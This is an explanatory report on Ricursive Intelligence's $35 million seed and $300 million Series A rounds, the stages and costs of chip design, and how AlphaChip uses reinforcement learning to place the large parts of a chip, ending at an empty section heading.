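# Ricursive Intelligence and its $300 million Series A

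## What was raised, from whom and on what terms?

Ricursive Intelligence, a start-up in Palo Alto, California, develops artificial intelligence (AI) for designing computer chips. Anna Goldie, its chief executive, and Azalia Mirhoseini, its chief technology officer, founded it in 2025, having earlier led Google's work on AlphaChip, a system that arranges the parts of a chip on its surface. In January 2026, less than two months after its public launch, the company raised $300 million at a valuation of $4 billion. It had fewer than ten employees, according to The Star's *Silicon Valley wants to build AI that can improve AI on its own* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report.

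The company wants to automate chip design from start to finish, cutting the time it takes from two to three years to weeks or days. It then wants to use AI to design better chips for training better AI, and to keep repeating that cycle, with artificial superintelligence as the eventual goal.

### The two rounds

Young companies usually raise money by selling new shares to investors in batches called rounds. The seed round comes first, often before there is a product. The Series A is the first large round after the seed. These names indicate the order of the rounds and have little to do with their size.

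Ricursive Intelligence (2025) announced its launch and its seed round on 2 December in a press release on PR Newswire. The company raised $35 million at what it called a "$750 million final valuation". The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital was the lead investor, which negotiates the price and usually puts in the most money. Ricursive planned to spend the money on AI research, computing power and getting its platform to its first customers. The release's sentence about customers is garbled ("It will hyperscale partners"), but the company seems to have meant large businesses and the operators of the biggest data centres.

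Sequoia is the only seed investor named in the release, and it confirmed its role in *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence*. There was probably at least one other seed investor. Wallstreetcn's *Established with a valuation of $750 million!* (2025), a digest of that day's press coverage, names Striker Venture Partners as a second lead. Striker's involvement is credible because NFX's *Investing Profile* of Brian Zhan lists him as both a partner at Striker and a seed investor in Ricursive. The Wallstreetcn digest also reports that Stephanie Zhan, the Sequoia partner on the deal, would join Ricursive's board and that, according to Goldie, more than 50 venture firms had shown interest.

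StartupIntros (2025), a database of funding rounds, also lists Brian Zhan, along with Max Gazor, Jennifer Campbell and Madhavan Ramanujam. It labels all four "angels", which normally means people investing their own money. The label is hard to trust, because the same entry also applies it to Stephanie Zhan, who was investing for Sequoia.

Ricursive Intelligence (2026) announced the Series A on 26 January: $300 million at a $4 billion post-money valuation. Lightspeed Venture Partners led it. Lightspeed manages more than $40 billion and was an early backer of the AI company Anthropic. The other investors were:

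- DST Global
- NVentures, the venture capital arm of the chip designer Nvidia
- Felicis Ventures
- 49 Palms Ventures
- Radical Ventures (the release has "Radical AI", an error dealt with below)
- Sequoia Capital, for the second time

Nvidia is the only company behind the round that designs chips itself.

Lightspeed confirmed its part in the round in *Investing in Ricursive Intelligence* (Chahal, Mhatre and Cader, 2026), and Felicis confirmed its part in *A step-change on the path to AGI* (Detweiler and Delcambre). Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that acted for Ricursive, published the same amount, valuation and list of investors. None of these sources is independent, so the $4 billion figure is based only on statements from those involved in the deal.

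Ricursive said it would use the Series A money to hire more researchers and engineers and to greatly expand its computing infrastructure. It gave no split between the two. With a staff that small, salaries would probably take years to use up $300 million, so computing power is presumably the larger expense. That would fit the explanation in The Star that new AI companies raise such sums because the computing they need is so expensive. Manufacturing is not among the stated uses. Goldie described the company's first phase as "just to accelerate chip design", and said it might later build its own chips and train its own models.

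### What the valuation means

A post-money valuation is the price per share in the round multiplied by all the company's shares, counting the new ones, so it includes the cash just raised. Subtracting that cash gives the pre-money valuation, the price the investors put on the company before they paid. For the Series A, that is $4 billion minus $300 million, or $3.7 billion.

The share of the company that the new investors got is the money divided by the post-money valuation: 300 / 4,000, or 7.5%. (Dividing by the pre-money figure is an easy slip, and gives 8.1%.)

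Ricursive has not published its share count, but suppose it had 100 million shares before the Series A. At a pre-money valuation of $3.7 billion, each share would be worth $37, so $300 million would buy about 8.1 million new shares, or 7.5% of the new total of 108.1 million. Existing shareholders did not have to give up any shares, but each now owns a smaller percentage of the company. Someone who owned 10% before the round would own 9.25% after it.

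| | Seed round | Series A |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 2 December 2025 | 26 January 2026 |
| Money raised | $35 million | $300 million |
| Valuation as announced | $750 million ("final") | $4 billion (post-money) |
| Pre-money valuation | $715 million, if "final" means post-money | $3.7 billion |
| Part of the company sold | 4.7%, on the same reading | 7.5% |

"Final valuation" is not a standard term. It seems to mean the post-money valuation, which includes the new cash. If the $750 million excluded that cash, the share of the company sold in the seed round would fall only slightly, from 4.7% to 4.5%. "Final" might also mean that Ricursive sold the seed shares in steps at rising prices and that $750 million was the valuation at the last step, in which case some seed investors paid less per share. The company has not explained the phrase.

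The Series A's pre-money valuation of $3.7 billion was 4.9 times the seed round's post-money valuation of $750 million, which is roughly how much the early investors' stake grew on paper. The headline valuation rose more, to 5.3 times the seed figure (4,000 / 750), because it includes $300 million in cash from the new investors. On the imaginary share count above, the share price went from $7.50 to $37, and the $35 million of seed money became a stake worth about $173 million. The actual gain may be a little smaller, since companies often create extra shares for employees at the time of a new round, which lowers the price of each share for a given valuation.

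The two announcements came 55 days apart, but the gap between the two price agreements could be longer or shorter. A company and its investors agree on a price some time before they publicise it, and Ricursive has not given the date of either agreement. Press reports also count from different starting points. *AI chip startup Ricursive hits $4B valuation two months after launch* (Bort, 2026) counts from the public launch in December. TechCrunch's later interview, *How Ricursive Intelligence raised $335M at a $4B valuation in 4 months*, uses a four-month count, which puts the company's actual start at around September 2025.

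### Terms that are not public

Neither Ricursive nor its investors have published how much of the $300 million each investor contributed, how much of the company the founders still own, how many shares are set aside for employees, or whether Lightspeed got a board seat. It is also unknown whether Ricursive received the whole sum at once or whether part of it depends on later milestones.

The missing term that matters most for interpreting the $4 billion valuation is the liquidation preference. Venture investors normally buy preferred shares, which entitle them to get their money back before founders and employees receive anything if someone buys the company. Under the most common version, the Series A investors could take either their original $300 million or their 7.5% of the sale price. If Ricursive sold for $1 billion, 7.5% would be only $75 million, so they would take the $300 million.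 They would do the same at any price below $4 billion, at which their 7.5% would be worth the $300 million they paid.

A preferred share with this protection is worth more than an ordinary one, but a post-money valuation is the price of the newest and best-protected shares multiplied by the total number of shares in the company. The $4 billion is therefore probably somewhat more than all the shares together were worth, even to the people who agreed to the price. The difference depends on terms that Ricursive has kept private.

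### The founders

Goldie and Mirhoseini have had nearly the same career. At Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, they co-founded a team that applied machine learning to computer system design and led the AlphaChip project. Both then joined Anthropic as early employees, returned to Google as senior staff research scientists at Google DeepMind, and left to start Ricursive. (Some accounts credit AlphaChip to Brain and others to DeepMind because Google merged Brain into DeepMind in 2023.) In *The Race for Self-Improving AI*, Toews puts them among Anthropic's first 20 employees. He is a partner at Radical Ventures and writes as an investor in Ricursive, but his claim is consistent with the vaguer "early employee" in both founders' biographies.

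Goldie studied computer science and linguistics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where she also earned a master's degree. According to an older MIT Technology Review biography, she worked at Google Brain while she was a doctoral student under Christopher Manning in Stanford's language-processing group. She has since finished the doctorate. She worked on Claude at Anthropic and Gemini at Google DeepMind, the companies' main models, according to her speaker biography for the RAISE Summit, a technology conference.

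Mirhoseini won Rice University's prize for the best thesis in electrical and computer engineering, and she too worked on Claude and Gemini. Her research includes mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of a large network for any given input. Most leading AI models now use this design. Unlike Goldie, she also has a university post. Stanford University's *Azalia Mirhoseini* describes her as an assistant professor of computer science and head of the Scaling Intelligence laboratory, and lists her as teaching a course on self-improving AI agents in autumn 2025, when Ricursive was getting started.

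At least one investor knew the founders long before the deal. Detweiler and Delcambre write that Felicis sponsors Mirhoseini's laboratory at Stanford and that Delcambre had known her for years. They say the founders began working together in 2018.

### Errors in circulation

The investor listed as "Radical AI" is Radical Ventures. The mistake began with Ricursive's own press release, which has "Radical" in the sub-heading and "Radical AI" in the text, and the company's law firm and TechCrunch repeated it. The New York Times had the right name, and Toews confirmed it by announcing Radical Ventures' investment in the Series A on the firm's own blog. Radical Ventures' portfolio entry, *Ricursive Intelligence*, gives the year of its investment as 2025, while *Ricursive Intelligence* from Lightspeed, the lead investor, gives 2026. Radical may have also bought shares in the seed round, signed early,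 or filed the deal under the year Ricursive was founded.

A more serious error appears in a headline in Caproasia's *Recursive Intelligence*, which describes Ricursive as a British laboratory that raised $500 million in a Series A at a $4 billion valuation. Only the type of round and the valuation are right. The $500 million figure almost certainly comes from a different company's round, as the title of the Financial Times' *Months-old start-up Recursive Superintelligence raises $500mn for self-teaching AI* suggests.

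That company, Recursive with an "e", is easy to confuse with Ricursive. Both are less than two years old and want AI that improves itself, and press reports in January 2026 attached a figure of $4 billion to each. Recursive's chief executive is Richard Socher, who used to run AI research at the software company Salesforce. *Recursive Superintelligence*, by GV, one of Recursive's lead investors, describes a system that learns to improve its own code, whereas Ricursive starts with chips. Recursive did not launch publicly until 13 May 2026, when it announced a Series A of more than $650 million, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm that advised on the deal.

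Bort warned her readers about the two names in January, in the TechCrunch report that Daniel Nenni reposted on the chip-industry forum SemiWiki. SiliconANGLE's *Ricursive Intelligence nabs $300M to speed up chip design with AI* (2026) identifies the right company and gives the right figures, but calls it "Recursive" in the second paragraph.

Ricursive has announced two rounds that add up to $335 million, the total the New York Times also reported. StartupIntros lists $670 million over three rounds, exactly twice as much, probably because it counted some of the money more than once.

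## Why does designing a chip take years and cost hundreds of millions of dollars?

Designing a chip takes two to three years, which Ricursive wants to cut to weeks. That time runs from a list of requirements to tape-out, when the design team sends the finished layout to the factory. Much of that time goes into revising the design until it meets every requirement at once, which engineers call design closure. People do most of this work, so salaries cost more than tools, as Chahal and colleagues pointed out when Lightspeed invested.

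The engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software, nearly all of it from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA. There are few public figures for how long each step takes, and most cover several steps together.

### From requirements to code

A project begins with planning. Product managers and architects study the previous generation of chips, rival products and customers' likely needs, then write a specification of what the chip has to do and how well, usually with targets for power, performance and area (PPA). Area matters because a bigger chip costs more to make. These targets conflict. For example, a stronger transistor switches faster but leaks more power.

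Architects turn the specification into a block diagram. They decide how much memory the chip needs and how wide the connections between its parts should be, run simulations to compare the options, and give each block an area budget.

Design engineers then write register-transfer level (RTL) code, usually in a language called SystemVerilog. At each tick of a digital chip's clock, small memory cells called registers store new values, and between ticks the logic computes the next ones. RTL code describes which values move where. *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) estimates that engineers write 20–30% of this code from scratch for most large chips. The rest comes from older designs and licensed blocks, such as Arm's processor cores.

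Verification engineers check that the code correctly implements the specification. They mostly use simulation, in which a test program feeds the design millions of random but legal inputs and compares the outputs with those of a reference model. For some blocks they also use formal verification, where software either proves that a property holds for every possible input or finds a counterexample. This is more thorough than simulation but becomes impractical for blocks that process a lot of data at once.

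A full round of simulation on a complex chip can include tens of thousands of tests and take thousands of processor-core hours. According to Wong and colleagues, engineers get through about 90% of the test cases quickly, but can spend weeks writing special tests for the rest. Once the tests have covered everything the team planned and no serious bugs remain, the team freezes the RTL. After that, engineers may only fix bugs, and each fix needs a formal review.

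Writing and verification overlap because engineers test each part as they go. Together they can take 12 to 14 months of a complex logic chip's roughly two-year design cycle, according to expert interviews in Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), a Chinese article about AI in chip design.

### From code to layout

The next step, logic synthesis, is mostly automatic. Software takes the RTL code and produces a netlist, which lists the circuit's components and the connections between them. Most of the components are standard cells, small logic parts from a ready-made library, and a chip holds millions of them. One kind, for example, outputs a 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. The netlist also contains macros, much larger ready-made parts such as memory blocks. Another program then proves that the netlist behaves exactly like the RTL code.

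Physical design engineers decide where the parts go, which the netlist doesn't specify. *OpenLayout* (2026), a paper on layout software, divides their work into floorplanning, power planning, placement, clock wiring and routing.

In floorplanning, the engineers use the netlist and the outline of the chip to decide where the large parts go. This step includes macro placement, which gives every macro a position and is the task that AlphaChip automates. According to *Trinity* (2026), a paper on AI floorplanning, floorplanning moves tens to a few hundred blocks, while the later placement of standard cells moves between 100,000 and 10 million cells. The blocks are large, and the cells and wires have to fit around them.

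*Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2020) says that the best existing methods needed human experts and several weeks for each of the dozens of blocks in a modern chip. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021) says that floorplanning took "months of intense effort." Ricursive's founders led both papers, which present a faster alternative, so they had some reason to choose high figures. But their explanation is plausible: commercial tools can take many hours, sometimes more than a day, to evaluate a single layout, and engineers have to try many.

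Power planning adds a grid of wires that supplies every part of the chip with a steady voltage. Placement software then puts the standard cells into rows, trying to keep connected cells close together while leaving room for the wires. Software also builds a branching network that delivers each clock tick to all the registers at nearly the same moment, since any difference reduces the time left for computing. Routing software lays the other wires, on up to 19 layers of metal in a fast AI chip. Engineers set up each of these programs, study the results and run them again with different settings. One pass through all the EDA tools takes months even for a large team, according to *VeriLoC* (2025), a paper on predicting design quality from code.

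The last step before tape-out is signoff. Engineers run programs that check the timing of every signal path, including at extreme temperatures and voltages, and confirm that enough power reaches every transistor. Other programs compare the layout with the netlist and with the factory's rules, which can fill more than 1,000 pages. If the design passes every check, the output is a file describing the shapes on every layer of the chip.

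### Why the steps repeat

A 5 GHz clock ticks every 0.2 nanoseconds. A signal that leaves one register has to pass through the logic and wires and reach the next register before the next tick. Before routing, the tools can only estimate how long the wires will be, and therefore how long the signal will take. Suppose they estimate 0.19 nanoseconds for one path, but routing then sends a wire around a crowded area and the actual delay is 0.22 nanoseconds. That path now limits the whole chip to about 4.5 GHz.

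The layout software first tries local repairs, such as using a stronger cell or boosting the signal halfway along its path. If those fail, an engineer has to change the RTL, perhaps by adding a register midway so that the computation takes two ticks instead of one. When a signal arrives too late, designers typically fix it in the RTL or in synthesis, according to *TicTacBench* (2026), a test of AI coding agents on this problem. Signals that arrive too early usually need a repair in the layout.

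The extra register solves the timing problem, but the result now arrives one tick later. Any part of the chip that expected it sooner has to change too, and engineers have to repeat verification, synthesis, placement and routing for everything affected. Wang (2026) warns in *Between Spark and Silicon* that the length of an edit is a poor guide to how much work it causes. One changed line can alter the layout and timing of a large area if the signal it controls goes to many places. In the worst case, the slowest path moves somewhere else.

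The physical steps also depend on each other. The position of the macros limits where the cells can go, which determines how much room and time remain for the clock and the wires. A design that looks better after synthesis is therefore often no better after routing, and Huxiu reports that finding this out can take days.

*Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) calls an RTL change just before tape-out the most expensive and painful part of human chip design. The three work at Verkor, a start-up that sells an AI agent for chip design, but the reasoning holds up. Such a change throws away finished work and may add new bugs when there is little time left to find them.

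### What a failed tape-out costs

After tape-out, the factory makes a set of masks, the stencils for printing each layer of the chip. A set for an advanced chip costs tens of millions of dollars, and the first chips come back 8 to 12 weeks later, according to Wong and colleagues. Capital Brief's *OpenAI finalising first custom chip design, says Reuters* gives a similar cost but a wait of about six months, unless the customer pays for faster manufacturing.

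If the chips have a fault that software cannot work around, the team has to find the cause, correct the design, verify it again and wait for another batch, a process called a respin. The cost depends on the fault. Teams leave spare cells in the layout, so they can sometimes fix a small logic bug by rewiring those cells, which requires only a few new masks. A larger change means repeating the whole design flow and usually buying a full set of masks. The delay can cost more than the masks. Wong and colleagues write that three months can be worth billions of dollars in the current AI market, although that can only apply to the best-selling chips.

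Respins are normal. In Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of respondents working on custom chips reported that their first silicon was good enough for production, down from 14.4% in 2024. Harry Foster, the company's chief verification scientist, put the historical figure at around 30% in Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*. The trend is probably real, but the exact numbers are uncertain. The 2026 survey had 320 participants from custom-chip projects, so 5% is about 16 people, and a change in recruitment in 2024 makes the older figures hard to compare.

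Some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins, a Synopsys executive told Semiconductor Engineering. More testing of each block would not prevent all respins. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) describes chips that fail when the hardware, software and power supply interact under real conditions, even though their blocks pass every check.

### Where the time and money go

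ChipAgents, a start-up that sells AI agents for verification, says functional verification takes about 60% of engineering time and RTL design about 25%, according to Huxiu, which leaves about 15% for all the other steps. The best industry-wide source, Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), summarizes the same survey of 604 engineers and managers and puts verification at roughly half of project time. Siemens sells verification software too, so the survey is not fully independent, but it draws on many companies and its figure is lower than the start-up's. Half is probably the safer number for a typical project. The share is higher for some chips, up to 70% of total effort according to Wong and colleagues.

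Verification takes more engineering time than you would expect from engineers' job titles. Even design engineers spend about 49% of their time on it, according to slides in ChipAgents' *AI Agents for Design and Verification*.

Krishna and colleagues estimate that a new leading-edge chip costs well over $400 million and takes hundreds of engineers 18 to 36 months. Salaries alone can explain much of that cost. Assuming an engineer costs $300,000 a year including overheads, 500 engineers cost $300 million over two years.

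The most widely quoted estimates come from the consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS). Shilov's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design* reports IBS's estimate for a large chip made with 2-nanometre technology, the newest generation in the firm's estimates. The $725 million total includes about $314 million for software and $154 million for verification. Verification is 21% of the total, but 37% if software is left out, which is one reason published figures for its share differ so much.

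Shilov also explains that few companies would pay the full $725 million, because they reuse or license much of the chip, while IBS assumes that a company owns no earlier designs and builds everything itself. Estimates for older generations vary widely. For 5 nanometres, ETNews' *Increase in costs for smaller micro-processes* gives an IBS figure of $416 million, but the Semiconductor Industry Association says more than $540 million. For 7 nanometres, IBS estimated $217 million, while the research firm SemiAnalysis knew of several start-ups that had spent $50 million to $75 million, including software and tape-out. "Hundreds of millions" fairly describes the cost of a large, mostly new chip made with the latest technology, but a small team with a narrower design can spend far less.

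The schedule also varies. OpenAI says that its Jalapeño chip, developed with Broadcom, took nine months from initial design to tape-out, though Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) count about 16 months from the first hiring.

### How much time would faster placement save?

Suppose a project takes 24 months, or 730 days, including four weeks of macro placement. Mirhoseini and colleagues reported in 2020 that their method needed less than six hours for a block. If all the macro placement took six hours, that step would be 112 times faster, and the project would be 27.75 days, or 3.8%, shorter.

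The general rule is Amdahl's law, which comes from computing: speeding up one part of a job helps only in proportion to that part's share of the total. Wang writes it for chip projects as

R = h + w₁/s₁ + w₂/s₂ + …

R is the new schedule as a fraction of the old one. Each w is a stage's share of the old schedule, each s is how many times faster that stage becomes, and h is any extra work the new method creates. Here macro placement has a share of 0.038 and a speed-up of 112, the other stages take as long as before, and h is zero. R is therefore about 0.962, and even instant placement would save hardly any more time.

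The table applies the same rule to other cases, using the middle of Huxiu's range (13 months) for RTL and verification.

| Change to a 24-month project | Time left | Schedule saved |
|---|---|---|
| Macro placement cut from 4 weeks to 6 hours | 23.1 months | 3.8% |
| Macro placement cut from 3 months to 6 hours | 21.0 months | 12.5% |
| RTL and verification cut from 13 months to nothing | 11.0 months | 54% |
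| RTL and verification cut to nothing, and macro placement from 4 weeks to 6 hours | 10.1 months | 58% |

To finish the project in four weeks, a company has to cut 96% of the schedule. All the steps together would have to fit into the time that macro placement alone used to take, so improving AlphaChip would not be enough. Ricursive also has to automate RTL design and verification, the rest of the layout work and most of the decisions that engineers make between steps.

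The calculation assumes that the steps happen one after another. If the team is still verifying other blocks while it places the macros, faster placement may save no time. It could also save more than 3.8%, because engineers who can get a layout in hours may discover a slow path while the RTL is still easy to change. Wang argues that avoiding respins could matter more than speeding up any single step. Each respin adds 8 to 12 weeks of manufacturing, so preventing one would save at least twice the four weeks that placement takes.

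## How does AlphaChip place the parts of a chip?

AlphaChip automates macro placement with reinforcement learning (RL), a way of training software by trial and error. It places a block's macros on an empty grid one at a time, gets a score for the finished layout, and adjusts itself so that high-scoring layouts become more likely.

While at Google, Goldie and Mirhoseini described the method in the 2020 preprint and the 2021 *Nature* paper, then added details in a *Nature* addendum in September 2024. Google DeepMind named the method in *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, published alongside the addendum, and released a trained version of the model.

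### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains software using only a score, called the reward, rather than the examples of correct answers that most machine learning needs. The software, called the agent, chooses an action in each situation, or state, and its policy gives each possible action a probability. Over many complete runs, called episodes, training makes the actions that led to high rewards more probable.

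Google DeepMind compares AlphaChip to AlphaGo, its program for the board game Go. For AlphaChip, the state is the partly filled layout, an action places the next macro in a grid cell, and an episode ends when the whole block has a layout. Unlike in Go, the pieces and the board change with every block.

A chip has too many possible layouts to try them all. Mirhoseini and colleagues calculate that 1,000 clusters of components can fill a grid of 1,000 cells in more than 10^2,500 ways, compared with about 10^360 positions in Go. Placement isn't necessarily harder than Go, though, because many of those layouts are almost equally good.

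AlphaChip places macros one at a time, although other programs move them all at once. Mirhoseini and colleagues chose this approach because it makes the rules easy to enforce. Before each move, the software can rule out every position that would break a rule.

### From netlist to graph

A block contains up to a few hundred macros and millions of standard cells. There are too many standard cells to handle individually, so a program called hMETIS first groups them into a few thousand clusters, trying to minimize the connections between clusters.

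The result is a graph in which each macro or cluster is a node. An edge joins two nodes if a signal passes through no more than four registers between them. The edge has a weight of 1 if there are no registers in between, and each register halves the weight. This gives the most weight to parts that have to exchange a signal within one clock tick, where a long wire does the most harm. Google's released code counts only direct connections, according to *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023), an outside evaluation from the University of California, San Diego.

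A neural network then encodes the graph as numbers. It starts with each node's type, width, height and position, and turns these into a list of 32 numbers, v. It then repeats two updates:

eᵢⱼ = f(vᵢ, vⱼ, wᵢⱼ)

vᵢ = the average of eᵢⱼ over all neighbours j

In the first update, a small network combines the lists of two connected nodes with a number for the strength of their connection, producing a list of 32 numbers for the edge between them. In the second, each node takes the average of its edges' lists. After one round of both updates, a node's numbers contain information about its direct neighbours, and after two rounds, about the neighbours' neighbours. Macros that handle the same data therefore tend to get similar numbers. Mirhoseini and colleagues suggest that this is why AlphaChip often places them close together, which helps timing.

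The encoder has to work on blocks it has never processed before. To find a design that could, the researchers first trained it on an easier task, predicting the score of a finished layout. They used 10,000 layouts, 2,000 for each of five blocks from Google's AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). The layouts came from different stages of earlier training runs, so they ranged from terrible to good. Once the predictions were accurate, they removed the layer that produced them and used the rest as the front end of AlphaChip.

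Two smaller networks use the encoder's output. The policy network assigns a probability to each possible position for the next macro, and the value network predicts the reward that the current layout will eventually get.

### Placing the macros

AlphaChip divides the block's area into a grid of at most 128 rows and 128 columns, choosing the number of each to waste little space. The grids in the *Nature* paper averaged about 30 rows and 30 columns, or roughly 900 cells.

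The largest macros go first, because a large macro might not fit anywhere later. For macros of the same size, the order follows the connections in the netlist, which can help the network learn to keep connected macros together. For each macro, AlphaChip goes through the same steps:

1. The encoder processes the graph, including the positions chosen so far, along with the identity of the current macro and general facts about the block, such as how much wiring it has room for.
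2. The policy network gives every grid cell a probability.
3. A filter sets the probability to zero wherever the macro would overlap another one, cover a blocked area or fill any grid cell beyond 60%.
4. The software picks one of the remaining cells at random, according to the probabilities, and centres the macro on it.

The random choice in the last step makes AlphaChip try different layouts for the same block, so their scores can be compared during training. In the 2020 version, Mirhoseini and colleagues described taking the most probable cell instead.

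### Placing the standard cells

Once all the macros are in place, AlphaChip roughly estimates where the standard cells will go, because most of the wires lead to them. It uses a force-directed method, which treats the netlist as a system of springs. Each connection pulls its two ends together with a force equal to its weight times its length, while parts that overlap push each other apart. The macros stay fixed while the program repeatedly moves each cluster of standard cells a short way in the direction of the total force on it. A limit on the size of each move keeps the clusters from swinging back and forth.

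The result is only an estimate for the score, and a commercial tool later places the real cells. In *That Chip Has Sailed*, a 2024 reply to critics, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean now recommend a different program, DREAMPlace, for the estimate because it gives better results.

### The proxy cost

The best way to judge a layout would be to run it through a commercial EDA tool, but that can take up to 72 hours and RL needs tens of thousands of layouts. At 72 hours each, 10,000 layouts would take 82 years on one machine. AlphaChip instead uses a proxy cost, which should ideally take a few milliseconds to calculate:

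proxy cost = wirelength + λ × congestion + γ × density

The reward is the negative of the proxy cost, so a lower cost means a higher reward. In the *Nature* paper, both λ and γ are 0.01.

**Wirelength** is an estimate of how much wire the layout needs. A net is a set of components that one wire has to connect. For each net, the program draws the smallest rectangle that contains all its components and adds the rectangle's width to its height. This sum is the half-perimeter wirelength (HPWL):

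HPWL = (max x − min x + 1) + (max y − min y + 1)

x and y are the column and row of each component. The program adds up the results for all nets, giving more weight to nets with many components, and scales the total.

**Congestion** measures how crowded the wiring is. The program draws a simple route for each net and adds up how much of each grid cell's wiring capacity the routes use, separately for horizontal and vertical wires. It then smooths these values and averages the worst 10%, so one overcrowded area raises the congestion score even if the rest of the block is nearly empty.

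**Density** measures how full the grid cells are. The 60% limit rules out the most crowded positions, and this term discourages crowding below the limit. The 2020 version had the limit but no density term.

Cheng and colleagues write that they had to reverse-engineer the calculation because the *Nature* paper does not document it clearly and Google released this part of the code only as a compiled program.

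The formula doesn't include timing or power. Mirhoseini and colleagues use wire length as a proxy for both, because shorter wires usually mean faster signals and lower power use. This is reasonable on average, but a layout with little total wire can still have one path that is too slow, and the reward would not reflect that.

### A small example

Suppose a block has two macros, M1 and M2, and one cluster of standard cells, K, each small enough to fit in one cell of a 4 × 4 grid. One net connects all three, and another connects only M1 and K.

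In the first layout, M1 is in column 1, row 1; M2 is in column 4, row 2; and K is in column 2, row 4. The net with all three components spans columns 1 to 4 and rows 1 to 4, so its HPWL is (4 − 1 + 1) + (4 − 1 + 1) = 8. The second layout moves M2 and K closer to M1.

| | Spread-out layout | Compact layout |
|---|---|---|
| M1 (column, row) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| M2 | (4, 2) | (3, 1) |
| K | (2, 4) | (2, 2) |
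| HPWL of the net M1–M2–K | 4 + 4 = 8 | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| HPWL of the net M1–K | 2 + 4 = 6 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Total HPWL | 14 | 9 |
| Wirelength (total divided by 16) | 0.875 | 0.563 |
| Congestion (assumed) | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Density (assumed) | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Reward | −0.884 | −0.578 |

To keep the example simple, both nets count equally, and the scaling divides the total by 16, the highest possible value for two nets on this grid. The compact layout gets the better reward, −0.578 compared with −0.884 for the spread-out layout. Its shorter wires raise its reward by 0.31 relative to the spread-out layout, while its worse congestion and density lower it by only 0.006 because each has a weight of 0.01.

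Congestion matters more on a real block, where good layouts have nearly the same wirelength. For one TPU block, Mirhoseini and colleagues reported wirelength scores of 0.047 and 0.048 for layouts from two methods, with congestion scores of 0.87 and 1.21. The difference in wirelength raises the second layout's cost by 0.001, while the difference in congestion raises it by 0.0034, even after being multiplied by 0.01.

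The best weights depend on the block. When Mirhoseini and colleagues tried several congestion weights on one TPU block, raising the weight made the wiring less crowded, up to a point, but made the wires longer. The best compromise was a weight of 0.1, ten times the one in their main experiments.

### Updating the policy

The reward is zero after every macro except the last, when AlphaChip gets the score for the whole layout. The advantage is that score minus the value network's prediction. If the prediction in the example was −0.70, the compact layout has an advantage of about +0.12 and the spread-out one about −0.18. The update makes AlphaChip more likely to choose the positions in the compact layout and less likely to choose those in the spread-out one. It also corrects the value network's predictions.

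A few lucky or unlucky layouts could push the policy too far in one direction. To prevent this, AlphaChip uses a standard RL method called proximal policy optimization (PPO), which maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

A is the advantage, and ρ is the new probability of an action divided by its old one. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Suppose ε is 0.2 and the old policy gave a position a probability of 10%. If the advantage is positive, raising the probability increases the objective only up to 12%. If the advantage is negative, lowering the probability increases the objective only down to 8%. AlphaChip then creates new layouts with the updated policy and repeats the cycle.

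The single reward makes learning slow. The researchers used Ariane, an open-source processor core, as a test block. Their version has 133 macros, so AlphaChip gets one score for 133 decisions. If one macro is badly placed and the other 132 are fine, the score doesn't show which one to move. AlphaChip can learn that only by comparing many layouts.

Later methods have tried to fix this. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) write in *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* that one such method, MaskPlace, gives a reward after each macro based on how much wirelength it adds. Their own method learns a reward for each step from layouts made with the help of human experts. They argue that experts also care about things that are hard to put into a formula, such as avoiding awkward gaps between macros. If they are right, more training on AlphaChip's proxy cost would not reproduce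 everything an expert does.

### Learning from earlier blocks

AlphaChip can use what it learned from previous blocks when it lays out a new one, whereas older placement programs start from scratch on every block. Goldie and colleagues call this ability AlphaChip's key advantage.

For the main results in the *Nature* paper, the researchers first trained the policy on 20 TPU blocks for 48 hours (pre-training). They then trained it further on a single new block for up to six hours (fine-tuning). The software stopped training earlier if two hours passed without an improvement of at least 0.5%. A pre-trained policy can also place a new block in less than a second without fine-tuning, but the layout is usually worse.

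The "under six hours" in the paper's abstract therefore leaves out pre-training. Pre-training used 20 graphics processors (GPUs) for 48 hours, or 960 GPU-hours, while fine-tuning used 16 GPUs for up to six hours, or at most 96 GPU-hours per block. A company that pre-trains once and then places ten blocks would use about as much computing for pre-training as for all the fine-tuning. If it places more blocks, pre-training makes up a smaller share of the total.

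Mirhoseini and colleagues expect AlphaChip to improve with experience because many blocks pose similar problems. For example, standard cells need space, and placing the macros in a ring around them keeps the wires short. The pre-trained policy left space in the center of Ariane for the standard cells without any fine-tuning, while a policy trained from scratch took many hours to start doing so.

On Ariane, training from scratch took 48 hours to get close to what the pre-trained policy achieved in six. The researchers then pre-trained on 2, 5 and 20 blocks, and the layouts for a new block improved with each increase. With only two blocks, the policy soon began to overfit to them, and its results on the new block got worse.

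All these improvements are in proxy cost or training time. Cheng and colleagues point out that the *Nature* paper does not show that pre-training improves the final measures, such as timing and power. According to a page they quote from Google's code release, training from scratch on Ariane gave results comparable to or better than the paper's pre-trained ones. The evidence that pre-training saves time is therefore stronger than the evidence that it produces better chips.

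The similarity between the old and new blocks probably also matters. Successive TPUs are a favourable case because they have many of the same kinds of parts, such as memory controllers and network blocks. Google pre-trained its released model on 20 TPU blocks, but its researchers recommend that other users pre-train on their own blocks, The Decoder reported.

### What AlphaChip leaves to other tools

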